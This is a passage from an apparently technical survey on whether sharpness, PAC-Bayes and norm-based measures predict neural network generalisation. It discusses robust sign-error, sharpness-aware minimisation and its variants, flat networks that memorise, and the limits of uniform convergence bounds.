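$\Psi$ is an average over many groups of networks, so a measure can score well and still order the networks in some groups backwards. Suppose a measure is always right about nine of ten changes to the training settings and always wrong about the other one. It orders 90% of the pairs correctly and has a $\Psi$ of 0.8. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, by Dziugaite and colleagues, objects to this kind of averaging. It argues that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, so a measure based on a theory should predict reasonably well for every change the theory is meant to cover.

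### Scoring the worst case

Their unit of comparison is an environment, a pair of settings that differ in one respect. An example is going from three blocks of layers to four with everything else fixed. They train ten networks with different random seeds under each setting, which gives 100 comparisons per environment. The sign-error of a measure $\mu$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\mathrm{sgn}(g'-g)\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mu'-\mu)\big],$$

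where $g$ and $g'$ are the generalisation gaps of one network from each setting, and $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are their values of the measure. It is the share of comparisons that the measure gets wrong. Averaging it over environments gives the counterpart of $(1-\Psi)/2$. Dziugaite and colleagues instead take the maximum, which they call the robust sign-error. It equals 1 if the measure is wrong about every comparison in even one environment.

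They also remove comparisons where the difference is too small to be reliable. With 10,000 test images, their rule discards pairs of networks whose generalisation gaps differ by less than about two percentage points, and gives more weight to larger differences. Jiang and colleagues counted every pair, so noise in the test set pulled their scores towards zero.

The experiment covered 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), with ten networks for each. The networks resembled those in the original ranking and were trained to the same cross-entropy loss of 0.01, but without dropout or weight decay. Six of the 24 measures came from PAC-Bayes bounds or the noise tolerances in them. None used worst-case sharpness, so the study did not test the measure that came first in the original ranking.

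### Where the measures failed

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each got every counted comparison wrong in at least one environment. An environment compares ten networks from one setting with ten from another. If all 100 comparisons count, a measure unrelated to the setting would get them all wrong in about one in 185,000 environments. But the noise filter can leave far fewer usable comparisons, and there were about 8,000 distinct environments before filtering. Some of these failures may therefore be due to chance, so how often a measure fails is more informative than whether it ever fails.

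By that standard, some PAC-Bayes measures did fairly well. When depth changed, most measures failed in most environments, but a few PAC-Bayes measures were reliable in some. Magnitude-aware tolerance to random noise ordered networks well when depth went from three blocks to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, even on average, although Jiang and colleagues had found depth scores as high as 0.93.

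On SVHN alone, many measures had low sign-errors in at least 90% of environments, and the path norm correctly predicted the effect of depth in every environment. When depth changed, the sign-error of PAC-Bayes with norm exceeded 0.01 in only ten environments, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and 6,250 training images. When width changed, it exceeded 0.01 in 16 environments, all with the shallowest networks and higher learning rates. Researchers can investigate these specific failures, which an average over environments would hide.

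More training data did not always lower the measures. The bounds divide by $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, but the complexity in the numerator can also grow with $m$. In some shallow networks, products of Frobenius norms grew so fast that the whole measure rose while the generalisation gap fell.

Dziugaite and colleagues confirmed that averaging hides such failures. When they pooled all the comparisons for a given change, such as from two blocks to three, across the other settings, the worst sign-error of magnitude-aware noise tolerance fell well below 1. They also fitted a straight line to predict the size of the gap from each measure, choosing the line with the smallest worst-case error. Some PAC-Bayes and path-norm measures were among the best predictors and beat a constant prediction. These measures therefore contain information about generalisation, but not enough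 to predict the effect of every change.

### Medical images and a competition

Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, tested 25 measures on networks that classify breast tumours in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. They varied only depth, which took the networks from about 68,000 weights to 152 million, and trained 20 networks at each of seven depths. They judged magnitude-aware tolerance to random noise the most consistent measure.

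The evidence for this is mixed. In the first experiment, networks trained on 3,574 images until their training error reached 1%, and the measure had the highest $\Psi$, 0.533, compared with $-0.048$ for PAC-Bayes with norm. The other two experiments used 562 images and ended training when the validation error stopped improving, which is closer to normal practice. In both, the measure correlated negatively with the generalisation gap ($-0.372$ and $-0.342$) and positively only with the test error (0.381 and 0.211).

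The sign changes because the shallowest networks underfitted. Their training and test errors were both high, so the gap between them was small. Vakanski and Xian therefore prefer the test error as the target in these two experiments. Even so, the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed training error did about as well as noise tolerance, with an average correlation over the three experiments of 0.38 compared with 0.36. Because only depth varied, the results also don't show whether a measure explains generalisation or just tracks depth.

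The NeurIPS 2020 competition on predicting generalisation asked entrants for a complexity measure that would rank unseen networks by generalisation gap. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (Mežnar and Škrlj, 2020) describes the entry that finished eighth. Mežnar and Škrlj defined seven simple scores, tried all 2,187 ways of adding, subtracting or omitting them, and kept the combination that did best on the sample networks. That combination used the share of weights that had moved unusually far during training and two statistics from brief retraining runs at different learning rates. None of the seven scores came from a PAC-Bayes bound, and a search like this can find a useful predictor without showing why it works.

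### Transformers and fine-tuned models

The studies described so far used convolutional networks and small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied transformers, the architecture behind most large models, and networks fine-tuned from a pretrained model. Their main measure was the largest rise in loss when each weight changes by at most a small fraction of its own size, typically 0.2%. Because this limit scales with the weight, the measure is invariant to the rescaling described earlier. They also tried random noise and other perturbation sizes.

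They made the task easier than Jiang and colleagues had by comparing only networks with the same architecture and training set. They looked for a strong correlation between sharpness and test error, or at least for the flattest networks to generalise well. The large-scale experiments supported neither:

| Networks | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | data augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | correlation near zero or negative |
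| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained with captions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, training length, augmentation and others | no useful correlation on ImageNet; flatter networks did worse on sketches and other unusual images |
| 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | random seed only | correlation of at most 0.04, even on a test where errors ranged from 45% to 95% |

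The learning rate plausibly explains the CLIP result. High learning rates tend to lead to flatter solutions, but they also destroy more of the features CLIP learned from its much larger pretraining dataset, and those features help with unusual images. When a network trains from scratch, a high learning rate often helps generalisation, so sharpness appears to predict it. In both cases sharpness tends to fall as the learning rate rises, and the sign of its correlation with test error depends on whether a high learning rate helps.

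These experiments test the earlier ranking only indirectly, because they mostly measure test error and the ImageNet networks did not fit their training data completely. Unusual images violate the assumption that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so a PAC-Bayes bound does not cover them. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. For these networks, test error and the generalisation gap are nearly equal.

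Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. With these groups pooled, the correlation was only 0.30 with one version of the measure and $-0.36$ with another. For the vision transformers it was as low as $-0.68$. The success of sharpness in the original ranking therefore depended partly on which training choices varied. Data augmentation, which Jiang and colleagues had left out, was one of the choices that weakened or reversed the correlation.

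A simple model shows why no single definition of sharpness may work everywhere. Consider the predictor $f(x) = \sum_i u_iv_ix_i$, whose effective coefficients are $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. Rescaling $u_i$ and $v_i$ in opposite directions leaves $\beta_i$ unchanged. One can choose noise levels that rescale with the weights, so that average sharpness is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness to $\max_i|\beta_i|$. If the noise is instead proportional to each weight, average sharpness becomes proportional to $\sum_i\beta_i^2$. Compare two sets of coefficients:

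| Coefficients | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 2 | 1 | ½ |

The first solution is flatter by the sum of sizes, the second is flatter by the largest size, and the two are equally flat by the sum of squares. The first solution is the better guess if only a few inputs matter, and the second if they all do. All three measures are invariant to rescaling, so we cannot use invariance to choose between them. The exact formula for the worst case assumes uncorrelated inputs, which is impossible with fewer examples than inputs, but the dependence on the data does not require this assumption. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a task where few inputs mattered, the sum of sizes had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss.

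### Keeping sharpness and complexity apart

Cheng and colleagues avoid the fixed formula that Jiang and colleagues used to combine sharpness and complexity. Among pairs in which network $i$ has both lower sharpness $S$ and lower complexity $C$ than network $j$, their contradiction rate is the share in which $i$ nevertheless has the larger gap $g$:

$$\text{contradiction rate} = \frac{\#\{S_i<S_j,\; C_i<C_j,\; g_i>g_j\}}{\#\{S_i<S_j,\; C_i<C_j\}}.$$

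One later study tested all sixteen pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures. Two of the sharpness measures were infinitesimal, namely the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after scaling by the size of each weight. The other two were finite-scale versions of these. The finite-scale version of the trace is the average rise in loss under noise with standard deviation $\sigma|w_i|$ on weight $i$, divided by $\sigma^2$. The main results use $\sigma = 0.5$. The complexity measures were the norm of the weights, the path norm, the product of spectral norms, and a "function norm" that depends only on the network's outputs.

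To compute the function norm, one runs the network on a fixed set of images, subtracts the average score from each image's class scores, and takes the square root of the sum of squares. Two sets of weights that compute the same function have the same norm. Cheng and colleagues relate the norm to PAC-Bayes by approximating the prior and posterior distributions over outputs as Gaussians of equal width, with the prior's centred at zero. The KL divergence between them is then proportional to the squared norm. This approximation motivates the measure but does not give a bound, because nobody has shown that a real network's prior and posterior produce such Gaussians.

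For each type of network, they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept 24 to 58 networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. With the norm of the weights as the complexity measure, replacing the trace with its finite-scale version lowered the rate for the ResNet18 without batch normalisation from 49.5% to 3.4%, as mentioned earlier. With batch normalisation, the rate fell only from 3.5% to 3.0%. The size of the perturbation mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue.

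Larger perturbations did not always help. The same replacement raised the rate from 24.5% to 39.5% for a vision transformer without its usual normalisation layers. It also raised the rate with function norm from 27.7% to 31.3% for the wide residual network without batch normalisation.

### How many pairs the rate covers

Because the contradiction rate leaves out every pair on which the two measures disagree, it matters how many pairs it covers. One can work this out from each measure's error rate on its own, over all pairs, which Cheng and colleagues also give. Let $e_S$ and $e_C$ be the separate error rates and $r$ the contradiction rate. When the measures disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of pairs on which they agree is therefore

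$$q = \frac{1-e_S-e_C}{1-2r}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula. All rows use the finite-scale trace to measure sharpness. The networks in the single-architecture rows have no batch normalisation.

| Networks | Complexity measure | Sharpness alone wrong | Complexity alone wrong | Wrong when both agree | Pairs on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | norm of weights | 19.1% | 36.4% | 3.4% | 48% |
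| ResNet18 | function norm | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% | 67% |
| VGG13 | norm of weights | 17.5% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 38% |
| Four architectures pooled | norm of weights | 36.1% | 39.4% | 29.9% | 61% |
| Four architectures pooled | function norm | 36.1% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 54% |
| Wide residual network | norm of weights | 46.3% | 41.9% | 40.0% | 59% |
| Wide residual network | function norm | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 66% |

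The 3.4% error rate for ResNet18 thus applies only to the pairs on which the two measures agree, which are just under half of the total. If the measures made their errors independently, they would be wrong on about 12% of these pairs. The actual rate is lower because each measure tends to be right where the other is wrong, which supports the view that sharpness and complexity contain different information.

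Combining two measures does not automatically give a better ranking. For ResNet18, sharpness and function norm disagree on a third of the pairs, and function norm is right in only about 54% of those. Following both measures when they agree and guessing when they disagree would be wrong in about 18% of all pairs, slightly worse than using function norm alone. A useful scalar measure needs a rule for trading sharpness against complexity, which the contradiction rate does not provide.

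When Cheng and colleagues pool architectures, function norm alone orders 88% of all pairs correctly, while the infinitesimal trace alone orders 68.9% of them wrongly. Combining the two still gives a contradiction rate of only 4.1%, but by the same formula they agree on only about a fifth of the pairs. A low contradiction rate can therefore occur even when one of the two measures is usually wrong.

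Measuring the gap in loss also favours function norm. If a two-class network misclassifies an image by a margin of 5, doubling all its scores leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the cross-entropy loss on that image from about 5 to about 10 and doubles the function norm. Jiang and colleagues ranked networks by the gap in error, so one could compare the two studies directly only if function norm also predicted that gap.

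The perturbation size cannot explain the modest scores in the original ranking either, because those measures already used finite perturbations. Jiang and colleagues may have lost information by combining sharpness and complexity in one formula, but Cheng and colleagues did not score that formula on their own networks. They also did not vary dropout or compare networks of different widths within one architecture, the changes on which PAC-Bayes with norm had done worse than guessing. For the wide residual network without batch normalisation, function norm alone was slightly better than the pair. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would help or some third factor is missing.

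### Sensitivity to small changes in training

A measure can also change greatly when generalisation hardly changes. *Position* calls this fragility and tests it by changing one training choice at a time. For a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST with momentum SGD, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it stayed near 0.1 with no consistent trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the starting value to between $10^5$ and $10^6$, and the norm then fell by four orders of magnitude as data was added. The test error changed little across the three setups.

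The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data. With Adam at the higher learning rate, it rose about a hundredfold over training and was still rising after the data had been fitted. A likely reason is that cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores grow, even when every training prediction is correct. Stopping all the networks at the same loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, limits this drift but does not remove differences between optimisers.

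PAC-Bayes with norm was less sensitive to these choices. But several PAC-Bayes measures barely changed as the share of wrong labels rose, just as PAC-Bayes with norm had barely changed between datasets. This is hard to reconcile with Neyshabur and colleagues' curves, which separated true from random labels, although the two sets of experiments used different networks and measured noise tolerance differently. Stability alone does not make a measure good, since the number of weights was among the most stable measures tested simply because it does not depend on training.

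*Position* compares these measures with a PAC-Bayes bound over functions, whose main term is $\ln(1/f)$, where $f$ is the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. This bound correctly ordered MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty and rose smoothly with label noise. However, its estimate of $f$ comes from a Gaussian process, which models infinitely wide networks, and does not use the trained weights. The bound therefore cannot explain why one optimiser generalises better than another, and Jiang and colleagues wanted a measure that predicts such differences.

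### Correlation and intervention

Even a measure that correlated with the gap in every environment might not cause it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the smallest weight vector separating two classes by a fixed margin. With $m$ examples, a bound on its error is roughly proportional to $\|w\|/m$, and the norm predicts the error well because easily separated data allow a small weight vector. But halving the weight vector after training halves the value of the formula without changing any prediction, so the error stays the same.

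*Position* proves that a similar intervention is possible during training. If normalisation makes a network's outputs independent of the scale of its weights, a suitable schedule of rising learning rates and changing weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as a fixed learning rate, but the weights can grow by orders of magnitude. Any measure based on their absolute size then changes even though generalisation does not. PAC-Bayes with norm should be less vulnerable to this than *Position* suggests if one remeasures the tolerated noise $s$, because multiplying every weight in such a network by $a$ also multiplies $s$ by $a$ and leaves $\|w\|/s$ unchanged.

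This intervention changes the weights without changing the function, so it can expose a bad measure but cannot show that flatness improves generalisation. The learning rate, for example, can change both sharpness and test error, and the CLIP experiments show that the relationship between them can reverse. Testing whether flatness itself has an effect requires changing it during training and checking whether test error also changes.

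## Training networks to resist weight perturbations

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known method for making networks flatter during training in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that minimise

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\hat L(w+\epsilon) + \lambda\|w\|^2.$$

The first term is the highest training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights, and the second is ordinary weight decay.

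### Two gradient steps

Finding the true maximum at every update would take too long, so SAM approximates the loss near $w$ by a straight line. The worst perturbation then points along the gradient $g$. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute $g$ at $w$ and move uphill to $w + \rho\,g/\|g\|$.
2. Compute the gradient there, return to $w$, and take an ordinary downhill step using this second gradient.

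This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The exact derivative would also contain second-derivative terms, which Foret and colleagues dropped to save time. In the one experiment where they kept these terms, test error was higher.

For a one-dimensional example, let the loss be $\tfrac12hw^2$ with $\rho = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, starting from $w = 0.3$.

| | Flat valley, h = 1 | Sharp valley, h = 10 |
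|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.3 → 0.27 | 0.3 → 0 |
| Gradient after moving uphill to 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| SAM step | 0.3 → 0.26 | 0.3 → −0.1 |
| Where SAM settles | alternates between ±0.005 | alternates between ±0.1 |
| SAM's first term at w = 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Ordinary gradient descent converges to zero in both valleys, but SAM keeps oscillating in the sharp one. If the sharp valley extended less than 0.2 to either side, SAM's uphill move would leave it, and the next step could lead somewhere flatter. SAM's objective is lower in the flat valley even if that valley's lowest point is up to 0.045 higher than the sharp valley's.

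### From average noise to the worst case

Foret and colleagues justify SAM with a PAC-Bayes theorem. The posterior is the trained weights plus Gaussian noise of width $s$, and the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero. Its width comes from a list fixed in advance, as in the earlier bounds. For $d$ weights, the best width on the list gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le \frac12\Big[1 + d\ln\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{d\,s^2}\Big)\Big].$$

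So far, this is a standard bound on the noisy network's loss, with the loss averaged over the noise on both sides. Two further steps turn it into a statement about SAM. On the left, the theorem assumes that noise does not lower the average loss on new data, so the fixed network's loss can replace the noisy network's. Foret and colleagues expect this assumption to hold for the final weights of a trained network, but not for all weights.

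On the right, they use the fact that Gaussian noise in many dimensions nearly always has a length close to $s\sqrt d$. It therefore lies inside a ball of slightly larger radius $\rho$, and the average loss in that ball cannot exceed the highest. Leaving out small logarithmic terms, the result is

$$L(w) \le \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\hat L(w+\epsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(1+\|w\|^2/\rho^2)}{m}}.$$

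The second step only loosens the bound, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer worst-case perturbations to random ones. The bound is also vacuous in practice. For a million weights with $\|w\| = 20$, 50,000 examples and SAM's usual radius of $\rho = 0.05$, the square-root term is about 15. It falls below 1 only if $\rho$ is more than four times $\|w\|$.

SAM also replaces the theorem's square-root term with weight decay of adjustable strength, and it approximates the maximum with a single gradient step. The theorem uses one perturbation for the whole training set, whereas SAM computes a new one for every batch, or for each processor's share of a batch. Foret and colleagues call the resulting measure "m-sharpness", where m is the number of examples that share a perturbation. They found that a smaller m gave lower test error and made m-sharpness a better predictor of the generalisation gap.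 However, this change loosens the bound again, because the average of separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average.

### Test errors with SAM

SAM's original gains were substantial for 2020. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the test error of a wide residual network from 18.8% to 16.5%, and that of a heavily regularised PyramidNet from 10.6% to 10.3%. SAM also produced flatter networks. In one comparison, it lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from about 24 to 1.

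Since a SAM update costs twice as much, a fair comparison gives ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. The ImageNet results, in per cent test error, allow this:

| Network | SAM, 100 passes | Ordinary, 200 passes | SAM, 200 passes | Ordinary, 400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 | 22.3 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2 | 20.3 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

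SAM does not help the smallest network on the smaller training budget, but its advantage grows with longer training, as networks trained without it begin to overfit.

Recent results are more mixed. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports that SAM lowered a small vision transformer's error from 43.7% to 42.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.3% to 14.4% on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) reports that SAM did not help a small language model fine-tuned on the GLUE collection of language tasks. The average score was 0.804 with the standard optimiser AdamW, 0.800 with SAM and 0.809 with the variant RW-SAM.

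Other variants change how SAM measures a perturbation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, fix how much the perturbation raises the loss instead of how far it moves the weights, and report consistent improvements over SAM. They argue that SAM's linear approximation responds mainly to the size of the gradient, whereas flatness depends on curvature. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, limit the spectral norm of the change to each weight matrix. Combined with Muon, an optimiser that uses the same norm for its own steps, this gave the best ImageNet accuracy of the methods they tested for both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. The spectral-norm perturbation helped least with optimisers based on Euclidean distance. The PAC-Bayes theorem behind SAM does not predict that the benefit of seeking flatness would depend on the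 optimiser or on how flatness is defined.

### Small batches and implicit bias

In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) compared three kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random noise, which the theorem starts from, barely improved on ordinary training. SAM with one perturbation computed on the whole training set, which the theorem ends with, also barely improved on it. Only SAM with a separate perturbation for every 128 examples helped substantially, and for any given weights this version has the loosest bound of the three. The theorem cannot explain why only this version works, although the result does not contradict it, because a looser bound does not predict a higher error.

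Small batches do not seem to help by making the single uphill step a better approximation to the maximum. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion took ten uphill steps instead of one, the test error did not noticeably improve. Foret and colleagues had similarly found that five steps produced more harmful perturbations near the end of training, but the error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 2.77%. *VASSO* (2025) reports that gradients from small batches can be so noisy that the supposed worst directions vary almost at random. Batch normalisation does not explain the benefit either, since small batches still helped in networks without it.

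A flatter network can generalise worse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks to zero training error with the same weight decay. SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% compared with 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% compared with 25.06% on CIFAR-100. When the batch sizes were equal, the SAM network was both flatter and more accurate.

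They suggest that SAM works through an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. In one version of SAM, which performed about as well as the standard one, the length of the uphill move is proportional to the gradient. If a network fits every example exactly and each example's gradient is zero, that move vanishes, and this version would stay at a sharp minimum as readily as at a flat one. Any advantage it has must therefore come from the route it takes to the minimum.

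They derive this bias approximately for the model $f(x) = \sum_i u_iv_ix_i$ from the previous section. SAM behaves like ordinary training from smaller initial weights, which favours solutions with a small $\sum_i|u_iv_i|$ and so with few active inputs. This helps if only a few inputs matter. The bias is typically much stronger when each example has its own perturbation, which would explain the benefit of small batches. But $\sum_i|u_iv_i|$ is also one version of average sharpness for this model, so the analysis does not fully separate implicit bias from flatness.

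In deep networks, when SAM is applied also matters. Switching from ordinary training to SAM for about the last tenth of training clearly reduced the test error. On CIFAR-100, starting with SAM and switching to ordinary training within the first 70% of the run gave no benefit. This is good evidence that SAM itself causes the improvement, but SAM changes more than sharpness, so the improvement may not come from lower sharpness.

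### Flat networks that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, construct cases where flatness does not guarantee generalisation. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks have two layers of weights and rectified linear units, and sharpness is the trace of the Hessian. The experiments use $d = 30$ and 100 training examples, and SAM computes its perturbation on one example at a time.

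| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | yes | yes |
| Bias terms | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, under a condition on the training set | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a unit's input. With biases, a network can give each training example a hidden unit that responds only to that example, and output zero on every input outside the training set. Wen and colleagues prove that no network that fits the data can be flatter than this one. A network with four active units computes the product correctly everywhere and is equally flat. Without biases, each unit's boundary must pass through the origin, so with enough examples no unit can respond to only one.

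In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but one that generalised much worse. So flatness does not guarantee generalisation, even among the flattest solutions. The last row of the table is harder to explain, because SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly even though memorising solutions are among the flattest there too. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to it.

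These examples refute an explanation based on flatness alone, but not PAC-Bayes bounds, which also contain a divergence. For 30 inputs and 100 examples, both solutions with biases have a Hessian trace of about 22.3, but the memorising units need large weights and biases to ignore every other input. In Wen and colleagues' construction, with the units just selective enough to do this, the squares of the weights and biases add up to about 113,000, compared with 68 for the four-unit network. The penalty in the earlier quadratic example grows with the cube root of trace times squared norm, so it would be about twelve times as high for the memorising network.

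Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, argue that such failures depend on unusual data. They consider Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions, with as many examples as input dimensions, and conclude that the flattest solutions generalise if there is little label noise and the network can represent the target well. They say Wen and colleagues' construction does not apply because it requires every training input to be a corner of the training inputs' convex hull, which they consider unlikely for Gaussian data. But $d$ Gaussian points in $d$ dimensions are almost surely all corners. With so few examples, even a network without biases can give each example its own rectified linear unit, and this network is again as flat as possible. Unless a further condition excludes such networks, the paper's conclusion seems to fail for rectified linear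 units.

### Minimising a PAC-Bayes bound instead

Training directly on a PAC-Bayes objective follows the theory much more closely than SAM does, because it uses random noise and keeps the divergence term. It produces a stochastic network with a risk certificate, which the ordinary network trained by SAM lacks.

Minimising a bound often increases test error, as it did for LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while SAM often reduces it. One reason is that minimising a bound involves much larger perturbations. In Dziugaite and Roy's first MNIST network, a typical noise vector had a length of about 30, roughly 600 times SAM's usual radius. Noise this large is needed to keep the divergence in the bound small, which isn't necessary when the only aim is to improve predictions.

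Training with large weight noise can be useful if the network will also run with noisy weights. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound for this case and argues that training with more noise than the network will have in use can give a tighter guarantee.

### Regularisers and explanations

Cheng and colleagues distinguish useful regularisers from explanatory measures. A regulariser is useful if penalising a quantity during training improves the resulting network in a particular setting, whereas a measure is explanatory if lower values go with better generalisation across many trained networks. Weight decay is a regulariser, but rescaling can make the norm it penalises an unreliable measure. They expect a good explanatory measure to be a promising regulariser in general, but not the reverse.

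SAM improves generalisation in many settings, but showing that flatness is the reason would require changing sharpness while holding fixed SAM's other effects, such as its bias towards sparse solutions. SAM's gains are therefore compatible with the poor correlations between sharpness and generalisation found for transformers and fine-tuned networks.

The evidence is clearer that training for flatness makes networks more tolerant of later weight changes. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained language models with SAM and with AdamW. The SAM models had similar or slightly higher loss on new text. But after fine-tuning to the same level on code, the 60-million-weight SAM model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the AdamW model. SAM's advantage remained among models with equal loss before fine-tuning.

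Watts and colleagues also applied SAM late in the training of a model with a billion weights. This reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after rounding the weights to 4 bits. Less damage from rounding could tighten the compression bounds for language models, although they did not compute any.

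## Theoretical limits on what these bounds can explain

Under Dziugaite and Roy's criterion, a statement such as "SGD finds flat minima" explains nothing until someone shows that flatness implies generalisation under realistic conditions. They apply this criterion to three popular claims about SGD: that it simply minimises the training error, that it implicitly penalises complex solutions, and that it approximates Bayesian inference. In 2017, none of these claims had a non-vacuous bound for real networks and data.

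One can ask three different things of an explanation:

1. The bound should be small enough to be informative.
2. It should track differences between networks, for example by falling when more data or greater width lowers the error.
3. There should be a reason why training reaches networks for which the bound is small.

Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 0.161 on MNIST is informative, but their bounds tended to be higher for architectures with lower test errors. Magnitude-aware sharpness tracked many differences in generalisation between Jiang and colleagues' networks, but it is not a bound. Dziugaite and Roy left open why training reaches large regions of low error. They suspected that SGD finds these regions only under certain conditions, one of which may be that the inputs almost completely determine the labels.

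### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how bounds change with the size $m$ of the training set. They trained a five-layer network with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, but the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$. Two spectral bounds, including the one derived earlier from weight perturbations, therefore grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the error by 70% and raise the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds scaled better with $m$ when the batches were larger.

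A PAC-Bayes bound centred on the initial weights avoids the product of norms but still depends on the distance from the initial weights to the trained weights. At a fixed noise level, the divergence per example would shrink only as $m^{-0.2}$, and the square-root penalty as $m^{-0.1}$. Sixteen times as much data would lower the penalty by just 24%.

### How uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the limits of these bounds to uniform convergence, the technique behind most of them. It requires the training error and the true error to be close for every network in some class at once, on all but a small fraction $\delta$ of the possible training sets. A smaller class gives a tighter bound, so they make the class as small as possible by keeping only the networks that the algorithm returns on typical training sets. In their examples, these networks all have a true error close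 to zero, yet the bound is still nearly vacuous.

The simplest example is a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm1$. Each input has a signal part $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$, and a noise part with $D$ Gaussian coordinates, each of variance $32/D$. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example. The final weights are $2mu$ on the signal part and $\sum_i y_i z_i$ on the noise part, where $z_i$ is the noise in example $i$, so the classifier stores a copy of the noise in every training example. With $D = 1{,}024m$, its output multiplied by the correct label is roughly as follows.

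| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 |

The classifier is right on almost all new examples but wrong on every training example when the sign of its noise is reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely as the original. Excluding up to a quarter of all training sets therefore still leaves at least one pair in which the classifier learned from one set has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the other. Any bound on the difference between these two errors that covers both sets must be close to 1.

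Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, using $m$ training examples, where $m$ ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000. Test error fell as $m^{-0.5}$. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have small, complicated fluctuations around the training data.

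The error on the reversed set is far above the true error, so the failure is in the harmless direction. A one-sided bound, which only has to rule out a true error above the training error, would not fail here, but Nagarajan and Kolter say they know of no existing technique that is purely one-sided. They also do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

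### Which PAC-Bayes bounds this affects

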